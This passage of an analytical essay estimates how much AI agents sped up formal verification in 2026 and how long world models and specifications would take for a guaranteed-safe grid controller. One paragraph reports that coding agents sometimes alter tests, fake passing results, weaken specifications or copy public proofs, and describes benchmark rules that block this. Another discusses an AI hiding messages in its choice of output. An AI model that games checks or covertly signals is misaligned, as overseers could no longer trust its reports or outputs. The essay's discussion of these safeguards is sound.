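Even the seL4 proofs do not cover the physical machine. They assume that the model of the processor matches the real one, but the model leaves out some details of its memory and the time operations take. A program might therefore still obtain a secret by measuring how long something takes. Klein and colleagues point out that ordinary testing also relies on assumptions, such as that the test cases resemble real use, and that engineers still need tests to check the assumptions behind a proof.

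These gaps are modest for a kernel because processor makers design their chips to behave predictably and publish descriptions of how they work. Power stations also come with documentation, but there is none for the weather or for customers' behavior. When the seL4 team's specification and code disagreed, the proof failed, and the team could use the failure to find the problem. Mistakes in the world model can't be found this way, because they don't make the proof fail.

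## Estimating how much AI shortens the proof work

The person-years behind seL4, CompCert and Flyspeck show how fast people write proofs by hand. In 2026, AI agents began to finish proofs of that length, and much longer ones, in weeks or days. When ARIA pivoted, Dalrymple expected commercial models to learn such work soon, and within a year he was proved right about writing proofs. The time saved is harder to estimate, because hardly anyone has done the same verification both with and without AI.

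### How AI provers work

An AI prover proposes a proof, or the next step of one, and a proof assistant checks it. The prover then uses the result to decide what to try next.

In a simplified version of the earlier battery rule, the controller may discharge up to 15 megawatt-hours in an hour, but only when the charge is at least 35. The claim is that a battery that starts with at least 20 never falls below 20. In the proof assistant Lean, people usually write proofs with commands called tactics, which replace a goal with simpler ones. A prover could begin with induction, which leaves two goals: the charge is at least 20 at the start, and if it is at least 20 in one hour, it is still at least 20 in the next. The first goal is already an assumption. For the second, the prover can split on whether the charge is at least 35. If it is, losing 15 leaves at least 20. If it isn't, the controller may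 not discharge. A prover that skipped the split would get an error, because discharging 15 from a charge of 20 would leave only 5.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to choose such steps by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its two neural networks. One translates problems from ordinary language into Lean. The other picks tactics based on the current goal and the facts it has already proved, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. DeepMind trained it with the method behind AlphaZero, its program for board games. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof practised on 80 million translated problems. A mistranslation does little harm, because the wrong problem is still a valid exercise.

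If a problem is too hard, AlphaProof generates variants of it and trains on those before trying again. For the battery, a variant might cover only the first ten hours. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the contest's hardest. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described the method in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*.

Another approach splits a theorem into lemmas before proving it. For *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), a general language model divided each problem into subgoals. The developers trained the prover on the finished proofs combined with the model's reasoning about the split. The trained prover solved 88.9% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics, but only 49 of 658 in the harder PutnamBench.

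By 2026, general-purpose models had taken over much of this work. They run as agents that edit a file, start the proof assistant, read its errors and try again, sometimes for hours. Kan (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a setup like this in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. The model proved all 318 lemmas in the reglang test set, of which earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

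### Formalising published mathematics

In March 2024, Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska started to formalise Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Over nearly two years, their team wrote a blueprint (a detailed plan of the proof in ordinary mathematical language) and about 20,000 lines of Lean. Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., then finished the main theorem in five days, and the project grew to 80,000 lines. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that generating the proof was easier than cutting it to 60,000 lines afterwards. Only one of the seven authors works for Math, Inc., so this account is more credible than a company announcement.

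In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The agents ran on an unreleased model that Anthropic compares to Claude Fable 5.1, and they used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model produces). A researcher occasionally gave them instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

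Earlier attempts had failed because, according to DAPLab (2026) at Columbia University, the agents lost track of the project's state and duplicated each other's work. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia that keeps a graph of which statements depend on which. An agent can pick any open statement and rely on the others without reading their proofs.

The 11 days and the small amount of human help are Anthropic's own figures, but others can check the proof itself. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a community project to formalise the theorem since 2024, reviewed it. According to Anthropic's technical record, Lean and two external checkers accepted it. The extra checkers matter because the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof of the same theorem appear valid (*A “proof” of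 Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

A team in Beijing used commercially available AI models to formalise the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional spaces (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026, *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*). They began in May 2026 by asking agents to formalise textbook chapters. The agents wrote about 500,000 lines, but progress was slow and the team was disappointed with the code. In September they started again with 90 milestones, each a precise Lean statement with its definitions, which mathematicians reviewed before or during the proof work. The agents then finished the main proof in just over two weeks.

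The mathematicians still had to step in. When agents could not apply a known theorem about complete spaces to a local problem, a mathematician found the missing argument and supplied references. Reviewers also found that a statement about families of curves lacked a necessary assumption. The finished project had about 3.2 million lines, and an independent checker accepted the proofs.

OpenAI's agents have written new mathematics along with the proofs. On 6 October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library and compared them with Mathlib. Intermediate claims made the proof longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. OpenAI's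 proofs also repeated more work that could have been done once and reused. These problems don't make the proofs invalid, but they make them harder for people to maintain.

Agents also submit proofs that fail. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) describes a 90-day campaign on algebra problems. Lean's kernel, the small core program that makes the final check on a proof, ran 443 independent checks and rejected 143 of the submissions. People wrote 1,114 prompts during the campaign, about a dozen a day.

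### Writing and verifying software

Researchers test AI on several kinds of software verification tasks. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that VeruSAGE has 849 proof tasks from eight Rust projects that people had verified with the tool Verus. In the benchmark CLEVER, an AI must write both the code and the proof in Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) introduces a larger set, with 11,533 candidate specifications for 2,045 programs, and the AI must prove or refute each specification. Its developers say they built the new tasks because their own prover had nearly saturated the existing benchmarks.

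AI coding assistants sometimes change the tests or pretend that tests have passed, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes. A proof checker removes some ways to cheat, but an agent that has to produce a proof could still weaken the specification or assume a difficult step without proving it. *SeVerus* (2026), another benchmark for Rust, therefore rejects a solution if the agent has changed the program, altered a specification or added an unproved assumption. It also had to guard against agents downloading the original proofs, since the source projects are public. Each attempt stops after four hours or $5 of computing.

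Benchmark tasks are small, so the large systems that agents verified in 2026 are better evidence of how long proof work takes. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT used Claude agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system based on Unix. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, close to seL4's size, and was not designed for verification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that the work took 102 days, including building a new logical framework. The finished development has about 1.6 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq, of which agents wrote nearly 1.3 million and tools generated the rest.

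One of their theorems is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers the kernel, the shell and several other programs, on a detailed model of the processor. During the proof the researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the processor, which the model's developers confirmed. The proof is public. The two researchers guided the work actively, with prompts totalling about three times the length of their paper.

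Gabriel Ebner of Microsoft Research delegated more of the work to AI. In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) reports that agents wrote a small JavaScript engine and a proof that it never crashes on any input. The engine includes a just-in-time compiler, the part of a browser that translates a web page's code into machine code while it runs. Attackers often exploit mistakes in such compilers. The first version took about ten working days, and the complete system, which supports two types of processor, took 29 days. It has 6,476 lines of C and about 485,000 lines of Lean.

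Ebner wrote 182 prompts, and 68 of them only encouraged the agent to continue. On the fifth day, he noticed that the agent was not using separation logic, a method that lets each part of a proof ignore memory it doesn't touch. His prompt to correct this made the agent convert about 28,000 lines of proof. SafeJIT is the most impressive result for the human effort involved, but also one of the least tested by outsiders. The code and proofs are not public yet, and an AI agent wrote the paper from the project's logs at Ebner's direction.

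Two further results are reported only by their developers. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 Rocq statements from a textbook on program proofs into Lean and proved the translations correct, 97% of them without help. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), GitHub's agents proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

### A range of speed-ups for the proof stage

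None of these projects has an exact human twin, but some have a comparison close enough for an estimate.

The natural comparison for xv6 is seL4, since both projects verified a kernel and built their own tools. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked full-time for 102 days, they spent less than seven person-months, about 1/37 of the 20.5 person-years spent on seL4. Calendar time fell by a factor of about 15.

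Ebner started with an existing framework, partly borrowed from the xv6 project, so the fairer comparison is with the estimated 6 person-years for verifying a second kernel like seL4 with the tools already in place. In proportion to its size, SafeJIT would need about 4.5 person-years, or about 13 months for four people. One person took 29 days. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic says only that people expected the formalisation to take years, and the table assumes two to five years.

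| Project with AI | Comparison without AI | Reduction in labour | Reduction in calendar time | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xv6: 102 days, two researchers | seL4 with its tools: 20.5 person-years over 51 months | About 37 times | About 15 times | Anyone can check the public proof, but the time is self-reported |
| SafeJIT: 29 days, one researcher | 4.5 person-years, or 13 months for four people | About 56 times | About 14 times | Nobody outside the project yet |
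| lf-lean: two person-days on the six hardest statements | 2.75 person-years, by Theorem Labs' estimate | About 300 times | Unknown | Only the company has reported the times |
| Fermat's Last Theorem: 11 days | An assumed two to five years | Unknown | 65 to 165 times | Outsiders have checked the proof, but the time is self-reported |

The lf-lean figure is the largest and the least reliable. It compares real work with a company's guess about hypothetical work, and it leaves out the time people spent building the tools. The statements also come from a textbook for beginners. The figure for Fermat's Last Theorem depends on the assumed human time, and mathematicians had already been explaining that theorem's proof in print for three decades. Sphere packing gives no usable ratio, because nobody knows how long the human team would have needed to finish.

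That leaves a speedup of about 15 times in calendar time for software. Ordinary teams will probably do worse. The agents on Fermat's Last Theorem and the team in Beijing both had to start again after a failed approach. A team that loses as much time to a false start as to the successful attempt would be about 7 times faster. A speedup of 7 to 15 times is a reasonable planning range for verified software with the models of late 2026. Formalising mathematics that already has a complete written proof may go much faster.

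Four people working at seL4's rate would need about 21 months for the 5,000 lines of gatekeeper code in the earlier example. A speed-up of 7 to 15 times would cut that to between six weeks and three months.

Labour has fallen more than calendar time because one or two people now do the work of a team. This helps a programme with few specialists, since each could supervise a different component.

AI may also make a system's size less of a limit on what people can prove. The seL4 curves imply that a specification ten times larger would need a hundred times as much proof, or over 16 million lines. Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, so length alone no longer rules out such a proof, although lines in different proof languages aren't strictly comparable. Agents' proofs are also longer relative to the code. SafeJIT has about 75 lines of proof per line of C, roughly four times seL4's ratio.

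Repairing proofs also takes less work now. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the source code of xv6, the compiled program changed throughout, and an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Most of those changes were small, and none resembled the new kind of permission that took the seL4 team a person-year, so it is unknown how well agents would handle a redesign.

### Why other projects may gain less

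All the fast projects started from something that people had prepared. Gauss had a blueprint and 20,000 lines of human Lean, including the definitions. Claude followed a 1995 account of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard points out in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that he was formalising a different, modern proof, so his project is not an exact comparison either. Zhang and colleagues needed a little over two weeks for the main proof, but about five months from their first attempts to the end. Even if the agents had been infinitely fast, the project would have taken more than four months. Preparation also took most of the time for SafeJIT's second processor. An agent spent a week preparing models, shared tools and specifications, using the proofs for the first processor as a pattern, and groups of agents then proved the remaining functions in three days.

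Engineers know how to run a power grid, but nobody has published a proof that a given controller keeps the blackout risk below one in a thousand. The agents would have to find the proof as well as formalise it.

Gaps in existing libraries are another difficulty. About 48% of the Poincaré project consists of background theory that Mathlib lacked. Formalizing one fact that the source book covers in an opening footnote took about 650,000 lines. Agents can fill large gaps like these, but people still had to choose and review the main definitions. Proofs about a power grid would need formal theories of power flow, equipment failure and weather, and their definitions are harder to settle than those of geometry.

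The theorems in the software projects are also narrower than a gatekeeper needs. SafeJIT's theorem guarantees that the program never crashes, but not that its answers are correct. A gatekeeper that approved every action would satisfy the same theorem. The seL4 proofs establish much more about the kernel's behaviour, so the comparison makes SafeJIT look better than it should, although SafeJIT's theorem does cover the machine code from the start. The SafeJIT proof also holds whatever results the processor gives for calculations with decimal fractions. This avoids a difficult problem, but a program that checks power flows depends on those calculations, so its proof would have to bound the rounding errors.

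Researchers publish successes, and they tend to choose projects that suit them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts in operating systems who laid out the proof plan themselves. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal-methods specialist describes designing and verifying a chip with AI agents on evenings and weekends, and does not claim that the case is typical. Nobody knows how many similar attempts people have abandoned without reporting them.

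Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. Zhang and colleagues spent about $25,000, mostly on AI subscriptions. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, the output tokens for Fermat's Last Theorem would cost $150,000, and the input tokens would add to that. By comparison, the seL4 team's figure of $362 per line comes to about $3 million for the kernel. However, subscriptions may not cover the companies' computing costs, and Anthropic used a model that outsiders couldn't buy at the time. Very long proofs also take time to check. The longest one in the algebra campaign, at 333,557 lines, took more than 24 hours on a single processor core, which would delay a grid operator who wants to update a verified system quickly.

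The most serious limit is that an agent can prove a statement that does not mean what people intended. According to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026), before trusting an AI's proof, a reader must confirm that it compiles, proves the intended statement, has no unfinished steps, and uses only accepted axioms. Software can check all of these except whether the statement is the intended one. Zhang and colleagues therefore reviewed each milestone twice, once as written and once as Lean interpreted it, to catch assumptions that the written version left implicit. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Hansen argues that a Lean check of a translated proof does not guarantee that the original proof in ordinary language is correct. Software specifications can also fail to match what people intended, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how CLEVER decides whether an AI's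 specification is right.

SafeJIT had two such errors despite a complete proof. The agent that wrote the proofs also wrote the model of the computer they relied on. That model left out the instruction cache, a small memory where a processor may still find old code after a program has written new code. The proofs therefore did not cover the first error, which was that the engine ignored the error Linux returns when it fails to clear this cache. The model also assumed that Linux places all of a program's memory below a certain address. This is untrue on some machines, so the engine could have shortened an address and used the wrong memory.

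Ebner found both errors by asking an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, not by looking at the proof. The agent took only minutes. Once he had corrected the model of the computer, the proofs failed at the faulty code and the agents could fix that code. The review worked because Linux and the processors have public documentation, which an AI can compare with the model. If the model of a grid leaves out an overheating transformer, the engineer who maintains that transformer may be the only person who knows it overheats.

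## Estimating the time to build and audit the world model and specification

AI agents can now write a long proof about a grid controller in weeks, but the proof is only useful if the agents have been given a model that includes facts such as that transformers overheat. Andrew Dickson, who wrote one of the most detailed critiques of guaranteed-safe AI, accepts that AI will help with proofs. But he argues that the hardest work is the modelling and specification that come first, where he sees much less evidence that AI can help soon. Nora Ammann, who later became director of ARIA's programme, replied to him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that people would have to produce models and specifications much faster than they ever have, but expects AI to make that possible.

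Both are partly right, because AI can speed up reading, drafting and checking, but other steps have to wait for a measurement or for people to agree.

### Choosing variables and collecting measurements

Modellers first decide what to leave out. A model of the grid could include every kettle in the country or just one number for each town's demand. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest thing to simulate, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But nobody has proved a limit on the springs' error, so a guarantee would need either that proof or a monitor that detects when real bounces differ from simulated ones.

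On the British grid, the difficult modelling choice is how to represent small devices. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project in ARIA's programme, Britain has to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade, and no central computer could direct them all. A modeller would therefore treat them in groups. Suppose a town has 10,000 electric cars, each with a 10% chance of charging at a given moment. If the drivers decide independently, about 1,000 cars will be charging, rarely more than 100 above or below that. But if the drivers all respond to the same hour of cheap electricity, all 10,000 cars could start charging at once. An AI controller that sets the tariff could cause this, so the model has to include the tariff.

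Dickson doubts that anyone can collect enough data for the threats that matter most. For a virus, he thinks an exact prediction would require simulating the whole human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Google scientists later mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes.

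Ammann replies that complete starting data are needed only for exact predictions. A safety model may only need to show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and it can do that from a range of starting conditions. This is a good answer for the grid, because if a sensor measures the frequency to within 0.01 hertz, the verifier can check every value within that margin.

But the modeller still needs evidence that the range is wide enough, and some of that evidence takes years to collect. Suppose an operator has records of demand for ten winters and no reason to think that any of them was special. The chance that the next winter will be the worst yet is one in eleven. Reducing that chance to 1% from records alone would take 99 winters, most of them from before the country had heat pumps. The modeller can instead assume that every heat pump runs at full power. This requires no measurements,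 but it may force the operator to keep far more generating capacity in reserve than it is ever likely to need.

### Encoding the science

Engineers already know the equations for power flow, so writing them in a formal language is mostly a matter of labour. Ammann expects AI assistants like those in ARIA's first thesis to do much of this work. She cites WorldCoder, an AI agent that writes its model of an environment as a computer program, as early evidence that this is possible. She doesn't want AI to do all the modelling, since its mistakes or hidden aims could then enter the model unnoticed.

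A narrow project can also use existing languages, such as differential equations or Markov processes (systems that move between states with fixed probabilities). A model that joins several fields needs the common language that ARIA's theory teams are still developing.

Dickson uses the 2021 Perseverance landing on Mars to show how much a proof about software leaves out. Engineers had used formal verification to check the software that landed the rover. But according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and about half of all missions have failed. If those figures are right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%. The remaining risk depends on rockets, parachutes and the weather on Mars.

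He also argues that even human-level AI might not help much, because experts have already spent millions of hours on modelling and are still far from what the guarantees require. This argument is weaker than the one about data. A thousand times as many expert hours would help greatly with steps that consist of reading and thinking, though they would do little to speed up a trial that has to run through a whole winter.

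### Bounding what nobody knows

Unknowns without reliable probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, enter the model as a set of possible behaviours.

Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen and probably some things that can't. It can therefore be imprecise without being wrong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, finds it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and useful.

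His worry has a basis, because bounds become loose when a program ignores the link between two quantities, as with the two neurons in the earlier battery network. On a grid, this happens if the model treats the power leaving one region and the power entering the next as separate unknowns.

The cars are harder to model because their behaviour is unknown. A million 7-kilowatt chargers could draw 7 gigawatts if they all ran at once, but on a typical evening they might draw a tenth of that. A verifier that allows for the full 7 gigawatts will reject almost every cheap plan. The modeller can narrow the range of possible demand by studying drivers, which takes time, or the operator can require chargers to start at staggered times. Steve Omohundro makes a similar point in a comment below Ammann's reply, saying that engineers design systems to fit rules they can reason about, as chip designers do.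 This is convincing for equipment that people build, although replacing a million chargers would take longer than modelling them.

Ammann suggests a bound for viruses that avoids simulating the body. A virus must enter a cell before it can infect anyone, so a computer could model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a human cell-surface protein would let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, that is 150,000 pairs. If each took an hour on one processor, a thousand processors would finish in about a week.

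Biologists would also have to measure how often the model misses a real interaction, which is harder than running the hours of computation. Dickson acknowledges that the bound would reject some useful gene therapies. It also covers only one route to harm, since a DNA sequence could be dangerous if somebody inserted it directly into human cells, as she mentions.

Omohundro would avoid modelling the biology by having DNA synthesisers make only sequences on a list that a safety board has approved. Proving that a synthesiser keeps to the list is much easier, but the board would have to judge which sequences are safe, and a sequence nobody has made before can't be on the list.

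Hatfield-Dodds has challenged supporters of guaranteed-safe AI to write a world model and specification for a biology laboratory that would prevent unsafe outcomes without stopping the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for research on genetic changes that spread through wild populations. The same experiment could be dangerous or valuable depending on what the organism does after it leaves the laboratory, and the purpose of the experiment is often to learn that. The surface-protein test and the approved list can protect a factory that makes known products, but neither meets his challenge.

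He also offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would produce a formally verified mechanical lock that can't be picked. Under the proposed terms, the design had to exist by the end of 2026, with at least three working copies and a thousand different keys. A supporter of guaranteed-safe AI wanted to take the bet, but later put the chance of success below 10%, because no suitable project had started in the previous six months. The likely failure is better evidence that few people have tried than that such a lock is impossible. But a lock is much simpler than a grid, so it is still a poor sign for any schedule that assumes physical models will appear quickly.

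### Turning intentions into a specification

Writing down a rule is quick, and AI can already do it, but it is hard to check whether the rule matches what people meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single 2 and gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Another removes every number that appears more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. A proof can show that a program meets either reading, but only the user knows which one is right.

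For software, researchers have found ways to shorten the user's part. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped build, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then asks the user to accept or reject a proposed answer for such an input. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems. The method suits experts with little time because they answer questions about cases without having to read formulas.

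A grid team could use the same idea. If one version of a blackout rule counted a four-minute outage in 300 homes and another did not, the software would show the outage to the engineers so they could decide whether it should count.

Lahiri also describes two checks that don't require a finished program. A specification is sound for a set of examples if it accepts every correct one, and complete if it rejects versions of them altered to be wrong. For a grid, engineers could collect 1,000 hours they agree were safe, then alter each one, for instance by raising the current in a line above its limit. A specification that accepts all the original hours and rejects 940 of the altered ones is sound on this set and 94% complete. The engineers can examine the 60 altered hours it accepted to find gaps in the specification. The result depends on whether the alterations resemble real failures, and large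 blackouts are too rare to supply many examples.

These checks can find mistakes that experts miss. Reviewers had given a "strong" rating to an AI-written specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It only required every element of the answer to appear in both lists, so an empty answer always passed. Automated checks found this fault, and they found five mislabelled or inconsistent specifications across the whole evaluation. If experts can miss an error in a two-line rule about lists, they can also miss errors in a grid specification, so their approval is only limited evidence that it is correct.

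Lahiri says that most results so far concern small, self-contained functions. Real systems have many parts running at once, and their specifications have to change as the systems do. The best complete example is 3DGen, which has turned the written standards for 20 network formats into verified code. Network standards are unusually precise, and no comparably precise document describes the interests of a grid's customers.

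Ammann reduces the task by specifying only the states that the system must avoid, and leaving the rest of what people want to a separate measure of performance. She also proposes that the specification should allow only one correct answer where a powerful AI might hide a message in its choice. This makes the specification harder to write, but it limits how much information the AI can send. An AI that picks freely among 1,024 equally good schedules can convey 10 bits. If only one schedule is acceptable, it can convey at most one bit, by answering or refusing.

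Agreement takes longest where the people affected want different things. Suppose a shortage forces the operator to choose whether to disconnect the North, the Midlands or the South first. The North would cut the Midlands first, then the South, then itself. The Midlands would cut the South, then the North, then itself, and the South would cut the North, then the Midlands, then itself. Two of the three regions would rather cut the Midlands than the South, the South than the North, and the North than the Midlands, so every choice loses a majority vote to another. AI can explain the options, but the regions still have to accept some procedure for choosing.

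ARIA has funded six teams to work on questions of this kind, including one led by Markus Brill on combining people's safety preferences and one led by Aviv Ovadya on public deliberation over specifications. The teams' methods may make decisions fairer and better informed, but it is less clear that they will make them faster, since people need time to understand a risk before they can accept it.

### Auditing the model and monitoring it in use

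Once AI writes the proofs, people have to focus on the specification and the assumptions. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann calls for tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and extreme cases, and that help experts express knowledge they have never written down. Dalrymple's 2023 plan would have divided changes into patches small enough for one expert to understand.

Most of the audit time would go into finding lines that are wrong in combination, correcting them and checking again. For example, a line about charging may be reasonable alone but wrong next to a line about tariffs. Checking each line separately would take a manageable amount of time. Suppose the grid model has 20,000 lines, two engineers check every line, and each checks 50 lines an hour, which is an invented rate. That takes 800 hours, or about five weeks for a team of four. At the same rate, a world model of 10 million lines would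 take 400,000 hours, or about 250 person-years, which 500 experts could finish in six months.

Reviewers must also confirm that the proof describes the actual machine. Dickson asks how anyone would know that a circuit board has no hidden defect or back door. Ammann proposes linking each proof to its system with cryptography and using tamper-resistant hardware. Cryptography can confirm that the right software is running but not that a transformer has the rating given in the model, so someone must still inspect the transformer. Grid operators already inspect their equipment, but an inspection regime for every dangerous machine in the world would take years to set up.

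After the audit, the operator can run the controller in parallel with the existing one, without letting it act, and record every measurement that the model did not allow. A year of this would cover all the seasons, but if all 8,760 hours passed without a mismatch, the operator could be 95% confident only that the hourly mismatch rate is below about one in 2,900. The earlier calculation that gave a 99.1% guarantee for a year assumed a rate of one in a million, which would take about 340 years to confirm by observation alone. The confidence therefore has to come mainly from cautious modelling, and from a backup that works even when the model is wrong.

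Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This criticism applies more to the name "guaranteed-safe AI" than to the method, since the guarantee always depended on the world model. Still, an operator should not tell the public that a blackout is impossible.

### What ARIA's application teams have modelled

ARIA's application projects come closest to testing these steps in physical domains. ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4m for about ten teams to start work in November or December 2024, and planned an £8.4m second phase about a year later. It invited work on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, among other fields.

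The start-up HASH leads SAILS, the pharmaceutical team that ARIA describes. Most of the team's work belongs to the first steps, choosing what to model and learning what customers need. Its 80 or more interviews show how much conversation comes before a formal model.

The SAGEflex team at Oxford began with test problems of increasing size and software for training and comparing controllers. In 2026 PSAL Oxford reported GradMAP, a learning method that coordinates large numbers of household devices while accounting for the network's limits and uncertainty. It also showed that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by quickly adjusting how much power their processors use. Both results concern controllers, and the team says that this kind of learning lacks safety guarantees. Connecting the controllers to ARIA's gatekeeper was a later objective.

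Neither team's public account gives the hours spent on its models, so the effort can't yet be estimated as it can for seL4. ARIA's planned schedule allowed about a year for preparation, and its programme ends in late 2027, so a team that advanced to the second phase would have had a total of about three years to reach a demonstration.

ARIA cancelled that second phase. In November 2025, Dalrymple explained the programme's new direction to ARIA and gave faster feedback as one reason to prefer information technology. An attacker can test a firewall thousands of times in an afternoon, while a grid goes through only one winter a year.

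### A schedule for one grid

The table gives rough planning estimates for a regional grid with good records and a willing operator. These estimates are judgements based on the steps above, because no team has published a complete set of times.

| Step | Time | What AI can shorten | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the variables | 1 to 3 months | Reading manuals and summarising interviews | Conversations with operators and engineers |
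| Fill gaps in the measurements | 0 to 12 months | Finding the gaps and designing trials | Seasons, and customers' responses to anything new |
| Encode the science and bound the unknowns | 3 to 6 months | Drafting equations and searching for counterexamples | Experts' decisions on how cautious to be |
| Agree on the specification | 6 to 12 months | Drafting rules and finding cases that need a decision | Agreement among the operator, the regulator and customers |
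| Audit | 3 to 6 months | Comparing the model with documents and testing extreme cases | Inspections and expert approval |
| Run in parallel with the existing controller | 12 months | Explaining mismatches | A full year of weather |

The parties can negotiate the specification while others measure and model. The quickest case then takes 1 + 6 + 3 + 12 = 22 months. In the slowest case, measuring and modelling take 18 months, longer than the negotiations, and the total is 3 + 18 + 6 + 12 = 39 months. Agents could write the proofs for the gatekeeper's software during the audit, so the proofs would add little time.

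If AI did all the encoding instantly and halved the time for choosing variables and for the audit, the estimate would fall only to between 20 and about 29 months. Even at best, that is a speed-up of less than 1.5 times, compared with the 7 to 15 times estimated for proofs. An operator in a hurry could skip the year of running in parallel and give the new controller limited powers from the start, but would rely much more on the backup.

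For a domain like this, the objections about missing data and imperfect models mean more work but don't make the project infeasible. Dickson's best counterexample is self-driving cars, a field with a lot of money and strong reasons to prevent accidents. Its formal models are still rough approximations, and no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. But a city street is much less predictable than a substation, because anybody can step into it. Ammann accepts this kind of limit and considers guaranteed-safe AI unsuitable for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour.

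### The dispute over a model of nearly everything

The Open Agency Architecture needs a far larger model. Dalrymple agreed in 2023 that building it would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The argument for this was that programmers have already built Microsoft Flight Simulator and *The Sims*, and that AI could extract the necessary science from about two million papers, only a few of which would contain crucial information.

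Some readers of the plan were unconvinced, including one with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry, who objected to the idea that the model "only" had to start at that level. Simulating a cube of material one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and chemists still can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. A cube a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains a billion of those smaller cubes.

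Defenders of the plan answered that the model would be a coarse projection of the world, not a simulation of every atom. That works when the fine detail can't matter, but a very capable AI might design a material that depends on detail the projection leaves out. The chemist suggested that the AI should then submit recipes, which people would test under strict security. This is sensible, but it adds laboratory work for every new invention. Ammann instead limits the approach to AI that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. That answers much of the objection, but it excludes the most powerful systems the 2023 plan was meant to control.

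Another sceptic asked how anyone would prove the safety of a highly efficient robot factory designed by a superhuman AI. He thought this was close to the minimum that would make such an AI useful. Part of the proof is feasible, because a fence, some sensors and a rule that every arm stops when a person enters need only a small model. But the factory also ships robots, and their effects depend on who the buyers are and what they do with the robots. Guaranteeing that those effects are safe requires the broad model again.

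Society is even harder to model. Readers pointed out that nobody can predict economies or ecosystems accurately over long periods, and that using the model would change the society it describes. New scientific findings would also keep making parts of the model out of date. Wide bounds can cover some of this uncertainty, but if they allow for every way a society might react, few ambitious policies will pass verification.

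One reader guessed that the simulation would take "closer to 60 years than 6", but he gave no calculation. Dalrymple's comparison with the Large Hadron Collider was about cost, not time. The collider took almost 14 years from its approval in 1994 to its first beam in 2008, and its builders knew from the start what they were building. AI that reads two million papers in a week would remove much of the labour of building a world model, but the experiments and the negotiations over what the model is for would remain.

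Ammann hopes to gain breadth differently, by using the same tools to build many narrow applications. Separate teams could work on ten domains at once and finish them all in about the time the slowest one takes. But a failure can pass from one domain to another, as when a telecoms fault disables the sensors on a grid, so somebody has to model each connection that matters among the 45 pairs of domains. Hatfield-Dodds fairly complains that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, and dangerous general AI when they argue that it is important. The two-to-three-year estimate applies to a closed, well-understood domain. It is only a minimum for general AI, because a model of the world has to include domains like the grid.

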